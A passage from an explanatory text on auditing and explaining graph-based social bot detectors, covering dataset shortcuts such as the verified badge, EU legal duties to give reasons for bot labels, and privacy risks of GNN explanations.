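Another check is to give a self-explaining GNN its own explanation as input and see whether it selects the same links again. It should do so if the first selection contained all the evidence that mattered. According to Tai and colleagues, earlier work found mismatches in every representative type of self-explaining GNN.

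Tai and colleagues trace the mismatch to message passing. The extractor scores a link from the vectors of the two accounts it joins, and those vectors depend on the surrounding links, so reducing the weight of some links changes the scores of others. In artificial graphs with planted patterns, however, the links in the pattern kept nearly the same score, and the changes mainly affected a subset of the irrelevant links. The researchers propose that the network learns a fixed signal for links it treats as important and for some it treats as unimportant, while the scores of the rest depend on what surrounds them.

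This division depends on how strongly the network is pushed towards short explanations. Under moderate pressure, the scores of the important links stayed stable. Under very strong pressure, these scores also began to depend on the links' surroundings, and the network's accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. A detector designed to give very short reasons could therefore be both less accurate and less consistent.

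Their correction, which they call self-denoising, lowers the score of each link according to how much it changed between the two passes:

$$\tilde m_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)}_{ij} - m^{(2)}_{ij}|)\, m^{(1)}_{ij}\big)$$

Here $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the first and second scores, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, a follow that scored 0.9 both times keeps its score, while one that scored 0.6 and then 0.2 ends up with 0.36. The method needs no retraining and added 4–6% to the computation. It improved explanations across several network types and datasets.

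A consistency check can miss an explanation that only encodes the label. For H, the first pass returns Q. The second pass has no real neighbours as input and returns Q again, so the explanation is perfectly consistent but unrelated to the three human-like accounts that determined the label. For A, the first pass returns P, but without A's neighbours the bot probability is only 0.50 and the second pass returns Q. The check would therefore detect the false reason for A but not the one for H.

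## Using explanations to find faults in a detector

A detector can be accurate because it relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset only because of how the researchers collected or labelled the accounts. An explanation of one label rarely exposes a shortcut, because a reason such as "no verified badge" sounds sensible for any single account. Explanations of many labels can reveal that the detector relies on the same reason nearly every time, and an auditor can then test that reason on the detector itself.

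### The steps of an audit

1. Explain the labels of several hundred accounts, correct labels as well as errors. A shortcut mostly produces correct labels on the dataset that contains it, so an audit of errors alone can miss it.
2. Group the explanations. Feature attributions can go straight into a clustering program, since every account has the same features. Neighbours differ from account to account, so the auditor first has to describe them by type, such as "verified followers".
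3. Look for reasons that should not count. This takes knowledge of how the researchers built the dataset, which the explanations do not contain.
4. Change the suspect input, keep everything else fixed and run the detector again.
5. Measure accuracy again, especially on accounts that do not fit the suspect pattern.

For A's detector, the fourth step could be to give every flagged account a badge. This lowers each score z by 2, which clears every account whose bot probability was 0.88 or less. If most flagged accounts are in that range, the detector depends heavily on the badge.

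Changing only the account's own badge is not enough in a graph-based detector, because message passing also carries the neighbours' badges to the account as part of their vectors. BotRGCN uses two rounds of message passing, so the auditor would have to change the badge of every account within two steps of the account.

*Truth over Tricks* (2025) applied the last two steps to misinformation detectors. It injected suspected shortcuts into the data and measured the change in accuracy. Trained detectors lost a lot of accuracy, while large language models that had not been fine-tuned on the task were much more robust.

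### The verified badge and the word "earthquake"

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, looked for shortcuts in eleven Twitter bot datasets. They trained decision trees that ask at most four yes-or-no questions in a row, instead of explaining complex detectors. They gave each tree only the types of feature that the best published detector had used. If such a small tree performs nearly as well as that detector, a simple rule can identify the bots in that dataset, and the rule can be read from the tree.

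| Dataset | Questions in a row | Accuracy of the tree | Difference from the best published detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | −0.08 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | −0.22 |

The rule for TwiBot-20 checks only whether an account has a verified badge. Its F1 was 0.86 and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on bots and on humans, was 0.80. The TwiBot-20 team counted every verified account as human, so the rule should catch every bot. The balanced accuracy then implies that it labels about 60% of the humans correctly and mistakes the other 40%, who have no badge, for bots.

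Two steps in the construction of TwiBot-20 produced this pattern. The team started its crawl from well-known verified users, and Hays and colleagues expect many verified users to follow each other, so the crawl probably collected an unusually large number of them. The team then automatically labelled the verified accounts human, so only unverified accounts could be discarded because annotators disagreed too much. The badge therefore partly reflects how the team assigned the labels.

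On cresci-2017, one rule checks only whether the account has tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project that used Twitter to gather information about natural disasters. When someone tweeted the word, an automated account replied with a question about their situation, and the researchers counted people who answered in natural language as genuine users. Every human in the dataset had therefore used the word, so the rule identifies that project's participants. Another rule, based on a different single feature, is equally accurate.

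In caverlee-2011, an account's creation date is an important feature. The researchers used decoy accounts to attract spam accounts for about eight months from December 2009. Twitter often suspends spam accounts quickly, so few of those collected were more than a month old when the collection began.

These rules would not matter much if they also held on other datasets. To test this, Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. With TwiBot-20 left out, accuracy was 0.80 on held-out accounts from the training datasets and 0.52 on TwiBot-20. Labelling every TwiBot-20 account a bot would have given an accuracy of 0.56, because 56% of the TwiBot-20 accounts in their study are bots.

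The forest used only the counts of followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships. The 0.52 is therefore evidence that these counts relate to the labels differently in different datasets, but it does not test the badge rule. Accuracy was higher on three of the left-out datasets, from 0.77 to 0.87. Hays and colleagues attribute this to shared accounts and similar collection and labelling methods.

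The badge rule would transfer badly to TwiBot-22, whose published counts are 95,398 verified users and 139,943 bots among a million accounts. The rule calls all unverified accounts bots, so even if every verified user were human, it would be right about at most 235,341 accounts, or 24%.

SHAP alone would not have established any of this. It can rank the badge first among a complex detector's features, but it does not measure how well the badge alone would identify bots. An auditor who suspects a shortcut should therefore also train a very small decision tree and compare its performance with the detector's.

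### Paid verification

In the corpus used in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, 46% of the humans and 1% of the bots had a verified badge. The corpus's datasets all date from before November 2022, when Twitter began to sell the badge through its Twitter Blue subscription. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) found a clear gap between what users thought the badge meant and what a subscriber had to do to get one. Twitter promised stricter checks when it relaunched the subscription in December 2022, but some accounts easily got around its requirements for account age and a linked phone number.

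The badge is still for sale on X. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the European Commission preliminarily found in July 2024 that the badge's design was deceptive, because it signals verification but requires only a paid subscription. The audit also found that recommendation code from 2023 explicitly boosted paid accounts. Greater reach gives bot operators a reason to buy the badge even if they have no detector to fool.

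Paid verification weakens the badge rule, which can now misclassify humans who do not subscribe as bots and bots that do subscribe as humans. Buying a badge would be enough to change A's label to "human". *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* lists paid verification among the changes that have altered the relative cost of attack strategies, but its detector still uses the badge. Neither TwiBot dataset can be used to measure how well the rule works now, because data collection for both ended before badges went on sale.

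### Explaining the errors

An auditor can also start from the accounts that a detector gets wrong. In 2024, Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues, in *Why a bot is undetectable?*, trained a random forest on TwiBot-20 using profile features and averages over each account's tweets, such as links or hashtags per tweet. It did not use follows. On 1,183 accounts it made 215 errors, for an accuracy of 0.82. That is the same accuracy as the badge question alone, although the errors differ. The forest flagged 165 of 543 humans and missed 50 of 640 bots. (The text of the paper describes the imbalance the other way round, but the table of results and two clusters made up only of humans support these figures.)

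They computed SHAP values for each of the 215 accounts, compressed them to two dimensions and ran a clustering program. It found five clusters, which covered 86% of the errors. The researchers then looked at the accounts nearest the centre of each cluster:

| Cluster | What the explanations had in common | What the inspected accounts looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Links per tweet pushed towards "bot" | Accounts with only two or three tweets |
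| 2 | Mentions per tweet pushed towards "human" | A bot posting plain text about sports, and a person promoting an event with a hashtag |
| 3 | Follower and following counts mattered most | Meme, political and influencer accounts that were hard for a person to label |
| 4 | Mentions and hashtags pushed towards "bot" | A journalist and activist who uses both heavily |
| 5 | Hashtags and links pushed towards "bot" | A real account with too few tweets |

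The first and last clusters point to a fault that an engineer could fix. The forest used an average over two tweets in the same way as an average over 200, although two tweets are weak evidence about an account. Lopez-Joya and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of posts before using such averages. BotRGCN might have the same problem, since it also averages an account's tweets no matter how few there are.

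They did not change the input and measure again, so it is unknown how many of the 165 false alarms the minimum would remove. An auditor could test this by substituting typical values for the averages of accounts with few tweets and recounting the false alarms.

The study also shows how easily a shortcut can be mistaken for a finding. The SHAP plot for the whole forest confirmed that verification strongly indicated a human, and Lopez-Joya and colleagues described it as a good way to tell whether an account is real. They could not have learned from the plot that the TwiBot-20 team had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

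### Accuracy by language

Some faults do not appear in explanations. Ng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FATe of Bots*, surveyed 51 papers on bot detection algorithms from 2015 to 2024 and found that 94.2% of the algorithms learned from X data and 84.3% from mostly English posts. They also tested BotBuster, a multilingual detector trained on 87,056 users who wrote mainly in English, on nine labelled datasets. Its average accuracy was 98.7% for English-speaking users, defined as those with at least 80% of their tweets in English, and 96.9% for the others.

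The error rate is 1.3% for English-speaking users and 3.1% for other users. The 3.1% average is uncertain because the published table gives identical accuracies for cresci-rtbust-2019 and cresci-stock-2018, and the language shares for cresci-rtbust-2019 add up to only 68.5%. This looks like a copying error. Without cresci-rtbust-2019, the average falls to about 2.6%, still twice the rate for English-speaking users.

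BotBuster's accuracy is surprisingly high on some of these datasets. On gilani-2017 it was 97.9% for English-speaking users and 97.4% for the others, whereas the best of the 35 detectors in *TwiBot-22* reached 78.6%. This is possibly because some of the accounts were in BotBuster's training data. If so, the language gap on new accounts could be larger or smaller than measured. Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, so these figures do not show whether people who write in other languages are more often flagged as bots or whether bots that write in other languages are more often missed.

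An explanation of a single label is unlikely to show that the label depended on the language of the tweets. A detector such as BotRGCN encodes language across the hundreds of numbers in a text vector, and an attribution for the whole vector would show only that the tweets mattered. An auditor therefore has to measure accuracy separately for each language, and can then compare the explanations of wrongly flagged accounts between languages to find out why accuracy differs.

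### Whether the links matter

Auditors of graph-based detectors also need to know whether the links contribute anything. The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare a detector with a version that has no graph component:

| Detector | Dataset | Accuracy with the graph | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | TwiBot-20 | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| RGT | TwiBot-20 | 86.6% | 82.6% |
| LMBot | TwiBot-20 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
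| BotRGCN | TwiBot-22 | 79.7% | 75.4% |
| RGT | TwiBot-22 | 76.5% | 75.4% |

The figures for *LMBot* (2023), which combines a language model with a GNN, come from its own study, and the rest come from *TwiBot-22*. Links helped in each case, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points. Removing the profile data from LMBot lowered its accuracy by 14 points. Feng and colleagues also found that the yes-or-no profile features, which include the badge, contribute most to BotRGCN's performance.

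BotRGCN's accuracy with and without the graph limits how many labels the links can have changed. On TwiBot-20, it is wrong about 14.3% of accounts with the graph and 17.4% without it. Since there are only two possible labels, the two versions disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, which is at most 31.7% of accounts. So at least two thirds of accounts would get the same label from a detector that never used links.

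An explanation that cites neighbours can still be faithful for such a label, because a detector that uses both profiles and links may rely on A's followers even if A's profile would have been enough for another detector. To learn what the detector uses, the auditor has to delete links and run the same detector again. Retraining without the graph shows whether the links contain information that the profiles lack. If they do not, an explanation that cites neighbours can describe the detector correctly without adding evidence that the account is a bot.

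The evidence from TwiBot-22 that links help detection is partly circular. The TwiBot-22 team had experts label 1,000 accounts and trained seven models on 800 of them. Three of these models were GNNs, including the type BotRGCN is built on. The team combined the models' predictions with eight hand-written rules, one of which used the verified badge, and trained a final classifier on the result to label the million accounts. GNNs may do well on this dataset partly because other GNNs helped produce its labels. People labelled TwiBot-20, so the gains from using links on that dataset do not have this problem.

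A better argument for links is that they may help a detector classify unfamiliar accounts. *TwiBot-22* divided its network into ten communities, trained detectors on one and tested them on another. BotRGCN had the highest average accuracy, 3.66 points above second-placed RGT. But the same process labelled all ten communities, so this is a weaker test than using a different dataset.

Links did not improve detection in a controlled comparison on a sparse sample of TwiBot-22. The master's thesis *Comparative Analysis of Graph-Based Methods for Detecting Coordinated Cryptocurrency Scam Networks* (Ogogo, 2026) compared nine methods on the same 5,000 accounts, with the same features and test procedure. One was a random forest that used only eleven features of each account's tweets. The others added communities, random walks through the graph or a simplified GNN. F1 scores, averaged over bots and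 humans, ranged from 0.480 to 0.503. The random forest without links tied for the best AUC, 0.691, compared with 0.678 for the simplified GNN.

The sample explains the result. Only 7.5% of its accounts were bots, so labelling every account human would score 0.480. All nine methods found almost no bots at the threshold they used. A random sample of 5,000 from a million accounts also keeps only about one in 40,000 of the links between them. The sample contained 313 links, and 94% of its accounts had no outgoing link to another sampled account. The comparison therefore shows how the methods perform when links are missing, and doesn't show that links are useless when they are present.

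Ogogo repeated the experiment on an artificial graph with 18,065 links. The simplified GNN reached an F1 of 0.945, while the forest without links scored 0.460. But Ogogo built the graph so that 65% of links joined accounts of the same class. Wu and colleagues found that in the real TwiBot-22 graph, most accounts linked to bots are human. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can use a strong signal in the links, but not that real follows contain one.

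Links between accounts appear to help modestly on the TwiBot datasets, and the benefit varies with the detector and with how much of the graph the researchers collected. Before showing a moderator an account's neighbours, an auditor can delete all links to each flagged account and record how often the label changes. If it rarely changes, the explanations should start with the account's own features.

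### Rules for a whole detector

Grouping explanations one account at a time is slow. A global explanation uses a few rules to describe when a detector assigns a label to any account. GnnXemplar, a method by Armgaan and colleagues, generates such rules in ordinary language.

The method first picks representative nodes, called exemplars. An exemplar represents another node if the GNN gives both the same label and the exemplar is among the nodes closest to the other in the GNN's internal vectors. The method adds one exemplar at a time, choosing the one that represents the most nodes not yet covered. For each exemplar, a language model then receives a sample of the nodes it represents and a sample of other nodes. The input for each node consists of its features, the mix of predicted labels among its neighbours, and how far the neighbours' features differ from the exemplar's. The language model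 writes a short program that returns true or false, receives the cases in which the program disagrees with the GNN, and revises the program. It then translates the program into a sentence. The method assigns a node to a class if any of that class's programs returns true.

Armgaan and colleagues tested the rules on eight benchmark graphs, none of which contains social bots. The rules agreed with the GNN on 78% to 93% of test nodes, while three older methods reached at most 56% or failed to run.

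One of the graphs, Questions, shows how a rule can expose a fault. Its nodes are users, and the GNN predicts whether each is active. Inactive users connect mostly to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described them as connecting to other inactive users, even though the rules agreed with the GNN on 92% of nodes. Armgaan and colleagues compared the true labels around inactive users with the GNN's predictions and found that it was wrongly predicting their neighbours to be inactive too. The rule had correctly described a wrong pattern that the GNN had learned. They suspect the GNN learned it because most users in the data are active, which rewards predicting the same label for neighbours.

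A bot detector could make the same mistake, since bots also link mostly to humans. To check for this, an auditor would compare the rule for bots with the measured share of bots among bots' neighbours.

A short rule can also hide how a detector treats a small group of accounts. The rule "no badge, and neighbours that look like bots on average" would summarise A's detector well, but it misses verified accounts whose neighbours have a mean signal above 1.25, which the detector labels as bots despite the badge. One such account might belong to a journalist followed by many bots. Because these accounts would be few, the rule could agree with the detector on more than 90% of accounts and still be wrong about the people most likely to complain. Auditors should therefore list the accounts on which a rule and the detector disagree and check what they have in common.

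### What an audit by explanation cannot find

An explanation can be faithful even when the detector is badly trained. If a detector trained on cresci-2017 learned to rely on the word "earthquake", a perfect explainer would identify that word, and its explanation would pass every test of faithfulness. Those tests only compare an explanation with the detector, so recognising that the word reflects how researchers found the human accounts takes outside knowledge.

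An auditor also cannot find wrong labels by studying the detector alone. A detector that has learned a labelling mistake repeats it, and its explanations look like those for any other label. The TwiBot-22 team's labels agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the accounts held back for testing. If bots were as rare among those accounts as in the whole dataset, labelling every account human would have matched the experts on about 86%. Hays and colleagues also cite research in which people tended to judge accounts to be bots when the accounts' political opinions opposed their own. A detector trained on such judgements could learn to treat political phrases as evidence. To separate real signs of automation from the annotators' bias, people would need to re-examine the accounts, ideally without knowing the original labels.

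An auditor also needs access to the detector. Hays and colleagues point out that platforms keep their bot-removal systems secret. An auditor who receives only a file of explanations has to trust whoever produced them. A developer can train a self-explaining detector to cite harmless reasons, or choose a flattering baseline or measure for a post-hoc explainer.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* used published code to trace the verification status into the inputs of X's ranking model, but left open how strongly the model responds to it. Answering that requires running the model. An auditor who can submit altered accounts and read the resulting scores can carry out the fourth and fifth steps of an audit without seeing the weights. For a graph-based detector, the auditor must also be able to alter the links and the neighbours' features, because changing only the account's own profile would miss any influence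 from its neighbours through message passing.

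## Explaining a bot label to the account's owner

An auditor can run altered accounts through a detector, but the owner of a flagged account usually sees only the result, such as a locked login or a sudden loss of readers, and has to guess the reason.

### What flagged people report

In May 2024, Ng and colleagues searched the Reddit forums for Instagram, Facebook and Twitter for the phrase "I'm a bot" and read the top 20 threads from each. In 41 of the 60 threads, someone said that a platform had mistaken them for a bot. Thirty of these users described a consequence. Seventeen could not log in or had lost access to their accounts, six faced limits on posting, three on actions such as liking, and two on messaging.

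Only nine posts mentioned an appeal. In five, users said that no appeal was possible, and in four, they had received no answer. One user had been waiting for Facebook to reply for seven months. Another gave up because Facebook wanted a phone number and a photo.

Ng and colleagues use these threads as motivating anecdotes, and the sample cannot support much more. People who got their accounts back within a day have little reason to post about it, so the threads probably overstate how often appeals fail. Nobody checked whether the users were telling the truth, and some may have broken a rule. It is also unclear from the posts whether the platform used a detector at all, or what kind.

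The threads are better evidence of how little flagged people know. Users guessed that they had liked too many posts, sent too many follow requests or scrolled too fast, but the platforms confirmed none of this. Some users then posted less, to be safe. One had paid for premium status on X and blocked bots on sight, yet received a notice that X had labelled the account harmful and restricted its reach. Most guesses concerned the user's own behaviour. If the detector was graph-based, the main reason could instead have been the accounts that followed the user, in which case posting less would not have helped.

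Platforms also adapt their enforcement to national laws and rarely tell users how, so a flagged person cannot know whether the cause was a technical error, a company policy or a legal demand.

### The duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a hosting service to explain its decision when it restricts a user because the user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms (Council of the EU, 2022). These restrictions include reduced visibility, loss of payments, and suspension of the service or the account. A bot label on a profile is not one of the listed restrictions, so the duty applies only if one of them comes with the label.

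The service must send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" that covers the facts it relied on, any use of automated tools, the term it thinks the user broke and why, and how to contest the decision. The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible and let the user make effective use of the available remedies.

A notice that reads only "our systems detected automated behaviour" would mention the automated tools but give neither the facts nor an explanation of the breach. A better notice would be hard to write for A. According to Ng and colleagues' summary of X's policy, X allows helpful or entertaining bots but forbids bots to spam, manipulate the platform, deceive people, or follow and unfollow aggressively. The summary includes no rule against having bots as followers or lacking a badge. Only A's follow growth resembles a forbidden behaviour, and it did not decide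 the label. A notice citing aggressive following would sound convincing but give the wrong main reason. Citing B and C instead would describe the detector correctly but would not identify any rule that A had broken.

Article 17 does not require a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Recital 55, part of the law's introductory text, describes such content as spread through intentional manipulation of the service, for example with bots and fake accounts. The wording of Article 17 supports limiting the exception to content that is itself deceptive, high-volume and commercial, with bots being only one way of spreading it, though a platform might read the exception as covering all suspected bots. On the narrower reading, a platform that suspends A for posting about football owes A's owner a statement of reasons even if it sincerely believes that A is a bot.

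The platform decides whether the exception applies, so someone wrongly classified as a commercial spam bot may get no statement and may not know what to contest. Recital 55 preserves everyone's right to go to court, but few people would sue without knowing the reason for the decision.

### Complaints and outside bodies

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to accept complaints about these decisions electronically and for free, for at least six months after informing the user. Users do not need to make legal arguments. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a platform cannot settle a complaint with software alone. Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

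The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, which include information that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". Evidence that a person runs account A and that the account broke no rule should therefore be enough. A's owner does not have to prove that the detector miscalculated. A reviewer who only reruns the detector would get 0.82 again and would not learn whether the label is right.

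If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any certified outside body with the relevant expertise. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex disputes. The platform must take part in good faith, though it can refuse if the same dispute has already been resolved. The decision does not bind either side, and the user can go to court at any stage.

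The DSA also requires most platforms to publish figures at least once a year, including the number of complaints, the median time to decide them, the number of decisions reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Certified dispute bodies must report how many disputes they received and how those ended. These figures cover far more cases than 60 Reddit threads, but they are easy to misread. If a platform wrongly suspends 1,000 people, 50 of them complain and 40 win, the reversal rate is 80%, but 960 people are still locked out.

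Readers would also learn little about bot labels from a reversal rate for all moderation decisions, because bot labels may be a small share of the total. A platform could publish the rate for bot labels separately, along with the share of suspended accounts whose owners complained.

### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers some of these cases. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for such automated decisions,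 to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Whether a bot label falls under Article 22 depends on the label's consequences and who decides on them. The case for applying the article is stronger when a platform suspends an account that a small business relies on than when it limits likes for a day. If a moderator makes a real decision in each case, the platform can argue that the article does not apply, although the owner can still ask for the data.

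The ruling that most clearly sets out what an explanation must contain, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns a credit score. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated with the same rule.

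The Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The customer had to be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining it. If the score she received differed from the one behind the refusal, the company had to explain the difference too.

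Two parts of this ruling closely match problems in explaining detectors. The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful, not just convincing. The Court of Justice also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which a change in the customer's data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not require one or specify how to choose the change.

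Publishing the weights of BotRGCN would not explain a bot label to the account's owner. A list of attributions comes closer because it identifies the data that the detector used, but the owner would need to know what each number was compared with. A counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the label, is easier to understand, but it may be one of several equally small changes and can differ between runs.

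In the credit case, the suggestion about varying the data concerned only the customer's own data. A graph-based detector also uses other people's data. If B follows A, the follow is data about both of them, but B's repeated tweets are data about B alone. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. A national law cannot rule out access in all such cases, as Austrian law did for trade secrets.

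### Two rulings against X

None of the rulings described here concerns a bot label, and the closest are about shadow bans, in which a platform makes an account harder to find without telling its owner. In July 2024, the Amsterdam district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) decided two cases that Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist, had brought against X. An automated system had restricted Mekić's account because of a post that it associated with child sexual exploitation. X lifted the restriction after a review but did not identify the post until about three months after it had appeared.

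The court found that X had violated the DSA by failing to give proper reasons for the restriction or provide an adequate point of contact. It also found that the shadow ban breached X's contract with Mekić and that X's terms contained an unfair clause. X had to pay compensation. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes this as, to the author's knowledge, the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the DSA. Mekić used a small-claims procedure without a lawyer, which suggests that an ordinary user could do the same.

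The other ruling applied the GDPR. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the factors in the automated decision and to provide details of "reputation scores", labels and an internal system called Guano, which records moderation actions on an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay and supplied some information in August 2024.

Reputation scores and internal labels are the sort of data a bot detector produces, so the order is a useful precedent for someone in A's position. But if X told A's owner only that the account had a bot probability of 0.82, the owner would know the result of the calculation but not the reasons for it.

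Similarly, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, a court in Ghent found that Meta had breached the GDPR by failing to disclose its use of automated decisions in a shadow ban, the logic behind them and their expected consequences. These are national court rulings on particular facts, so other courts may apply the same rules differently.

### What A's owner could be told

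A useful reason lets the owner do at least one of two things, which are to contest the label or to avoid it in future. The table lists changes to A that the owner could make and their effect on the bot probability, which starts at 0.82:

| Change | Bot probability | Label | Evidence about who runs A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a verified badge | 0.38 | Human | None if the badge only requires payment |
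| Stop following new accounts quickly | 0.73 | Bot | Some |
| Block B | 0.66 | Bot | Little |
| Block B and C | 0.27 | Human | Little |
| Unfollow D | 0.88 | Bot | None |
| Follow four more accounts like E | 0.44 | Human | None |

Adding the badge is the simplest change that flips the label, since it lowers z from 1.5 to −0.5. But giving this as the explanation amounts to telling A's owner that the account would not have been labeled a bot if they had paid for a badge. That has nothing to do with whether the account is automated, and a bot operator can get a badge as easily as a person can. Detectors trained on TwiBot-20 are also known to use the badge as a shortcut.

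Following accounts too quickly is the only input in the table that is both A's own behavior and relevant to automation. The owner can check and change this behavior, but the label would stay the same. If the platform gave only this reason, the owner would slow down, find the account still flagged, and reasonably conclude that the platform had not been honest.

A would not have its bot label without the follows from B and C. A's owner is less responsible for these follows than for the other reasons behind the label, because B and C chose to follow A. The owner can still remove the links by blocking both accounts, since blocking on X also ends a follow. That would work for A but not for the larger version of A with 4,000 neighbours, whose owner would have to block 1,500 accounts.

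Unfollowing the neutral account D moves the account further toward the bot label. Following four more human-like accounts changes the label to human, but bots also disguise themselves this way. A human owner who took the explanation as advice would learn to look human to the detector.

For these reasons, what A's owner can contest matters more than what the owner can change. The label rests mainly on two accounts that somebody else controls, and an owner who knows this can say so. A reviewer who knows it can see that the case against A is weak. A notice for A might read:

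> An automated system labelled your account as probably run by software, mainly because two of your followers look automated to the system. It would not have applied the label without them. You have also followed new accounts quickly, which raised the score a little. One account you follow lowered it. About one in four accounts this system flags belongs to a real person. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

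The error rate in this example assumes that A's detector is about as precise as BotRGCN was on TwiBot-22. With the rate included, the owner can see that an appeal is reasonable, and the reviewer can see that the label is not settled. Ng and colleagues point out that reducing a probability to "bot" or "human" hides this uncertainty. A's score of 0.82 cannot replace the error rate, because a detector's scores may not match the actual frequency of bots among accounts with those scores.

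The notice also mentions the account that counted in A's favour, which GNNExplainer and similar methods would leave out. It does not mention the missing badge, although some attribution methods would count it as a reason. Deciding whether to include it means judging the detector as well as A. If the platform is unwilling to tell people that the badge counts, it should probably remove the badge from the detector's inputs rather than just omit it from the notice.

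The notice still does not identify a rule that A broke, because A may not have broken one. To suspend the account, the platform needs evidence of a violation from another source, such as A's posts or login records.

### Naming the followers

The notice refers to "two accounts that follow you" and does not name B and C. A's owner can normally see who follows A, so the only private information is that the detector classified B and C as likely automated. If that classification is wrong and the notice names them, the platform would be falsely accusing two real people to A's owner, who might then block them or accuse them in public.

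Leaving out the names does not help much here, because B and C are A's only followers, so "two accounts that follow you" identifies both of them. For an account with thousands of followers, "about half of the accounts linked to you look automated" would reveal little about any one of them. Followers of small accounts therefore have the least protection, and a platform could use a vaguer phrase, such as "some of the accounts linked to you", when an account has very few links.

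More elaborate detectors can be harder to explain without revealing information about other people. In a detector with two rounds of message passing, the reason for A's label may involve accounts that follow B. A's owner has never seen these accounts, and their profiles may be private. Facebook's Deep Entity Classification also used shared devices and internet addresses. Citing such a link could reveal that a stranger had used the same device.

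Even explanations that name nobody can reveal links. Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra (2026), in *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations*, studied an attacker who sees only feature attributions for the nodes of a graph and tries to work out which nodes are connected. This can succeed because a GNN mixes the features of linked nodes, so their explanations tend to be related. The usual defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each explanation before release. In the main version, the noise has a standard deviation of

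$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Here Δ is the most that the protected data can change an explanation, ε sets the strength of the protection (a smaller value means more noise), and δ is a small allowance for failure, set to 0.00001 in the experiments.

The attack uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise step by step. The model starts from a random guess at the links and uses the noisy explanations to refine it. The attacker is assumed to see explanations for half of the nodes and to know the approximate noise level. With ε = 5, the best version of the attack had an AUC above 0.7 on five of seven graphs. The attack's performance fell close to random guessing only when ε was 0.1 or less.

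That much noise would ruin an explanation for A's owner. If Δ were 1, the same size as B's contribution to A's score, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1 at ε = 5, where the attack still works, and about 48 at ε = 0.1. The owner would get numbers almost unrelated to the decision, which could hardly explain the principles "actually applied".

The risk also depends on the explanation method. On Cora, a citation network in which linked papers usually share a topic, the attack on one type of GNN reached an AUC of 0.84 with GNNExplainer's explanations and 0.74 with plain gradients. On a film graph where linked nodes usually differ, the AUC was 0.48 with GNNExplainer and 0.82 with gradients. Sahoo and colleagues therefore recommend gradient methods for networks with high homophily, including many social networks, and advise setting ε to 0.5 or less. It is unclear whether a follow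 graph with bots counts as high-homophily, because in TwiBot-22 both humans and bots link mostly to humans.

None of the seven graphs contains social bots, and the attack needs special handling for graphs of more than about 1,000 nodes. An attacker would also need explanations for a large share of the accounts in one part of the network, while a platform would normally send each explanation only to the account's owner. The result matters most for a public service that explains any account on request, as Bot-Detective did. In a notice to one owner, a short statement about groups of neighbours gives a usable reason without revealing a long list of precise attributions.

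### Detail that would help bot operators

Bot operators also receive these explanations, because the platform does not know which accounts it has wrongly flagged. Ng and colleagues warn that revealing the features behind a label would help operators avoid those features. They suggest explaining detectors through aggregated results and broader patterns instead of feature attributions.

The warning is sound, but some explanations help an operator more than others. If an attribution showed A's owner that a follow-growth value of 1 contributed 0.5 to a linear detector's score, the owner would know the exact weight of that feature. Real detectors are not linear, but an operator with thousands of flagged accounts could collect enough attributions to build a good imitation and test new bots on it. Telling the owner that A would be labelled human without two of its followers reveals much less, because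 it covers one account and gives no weights.

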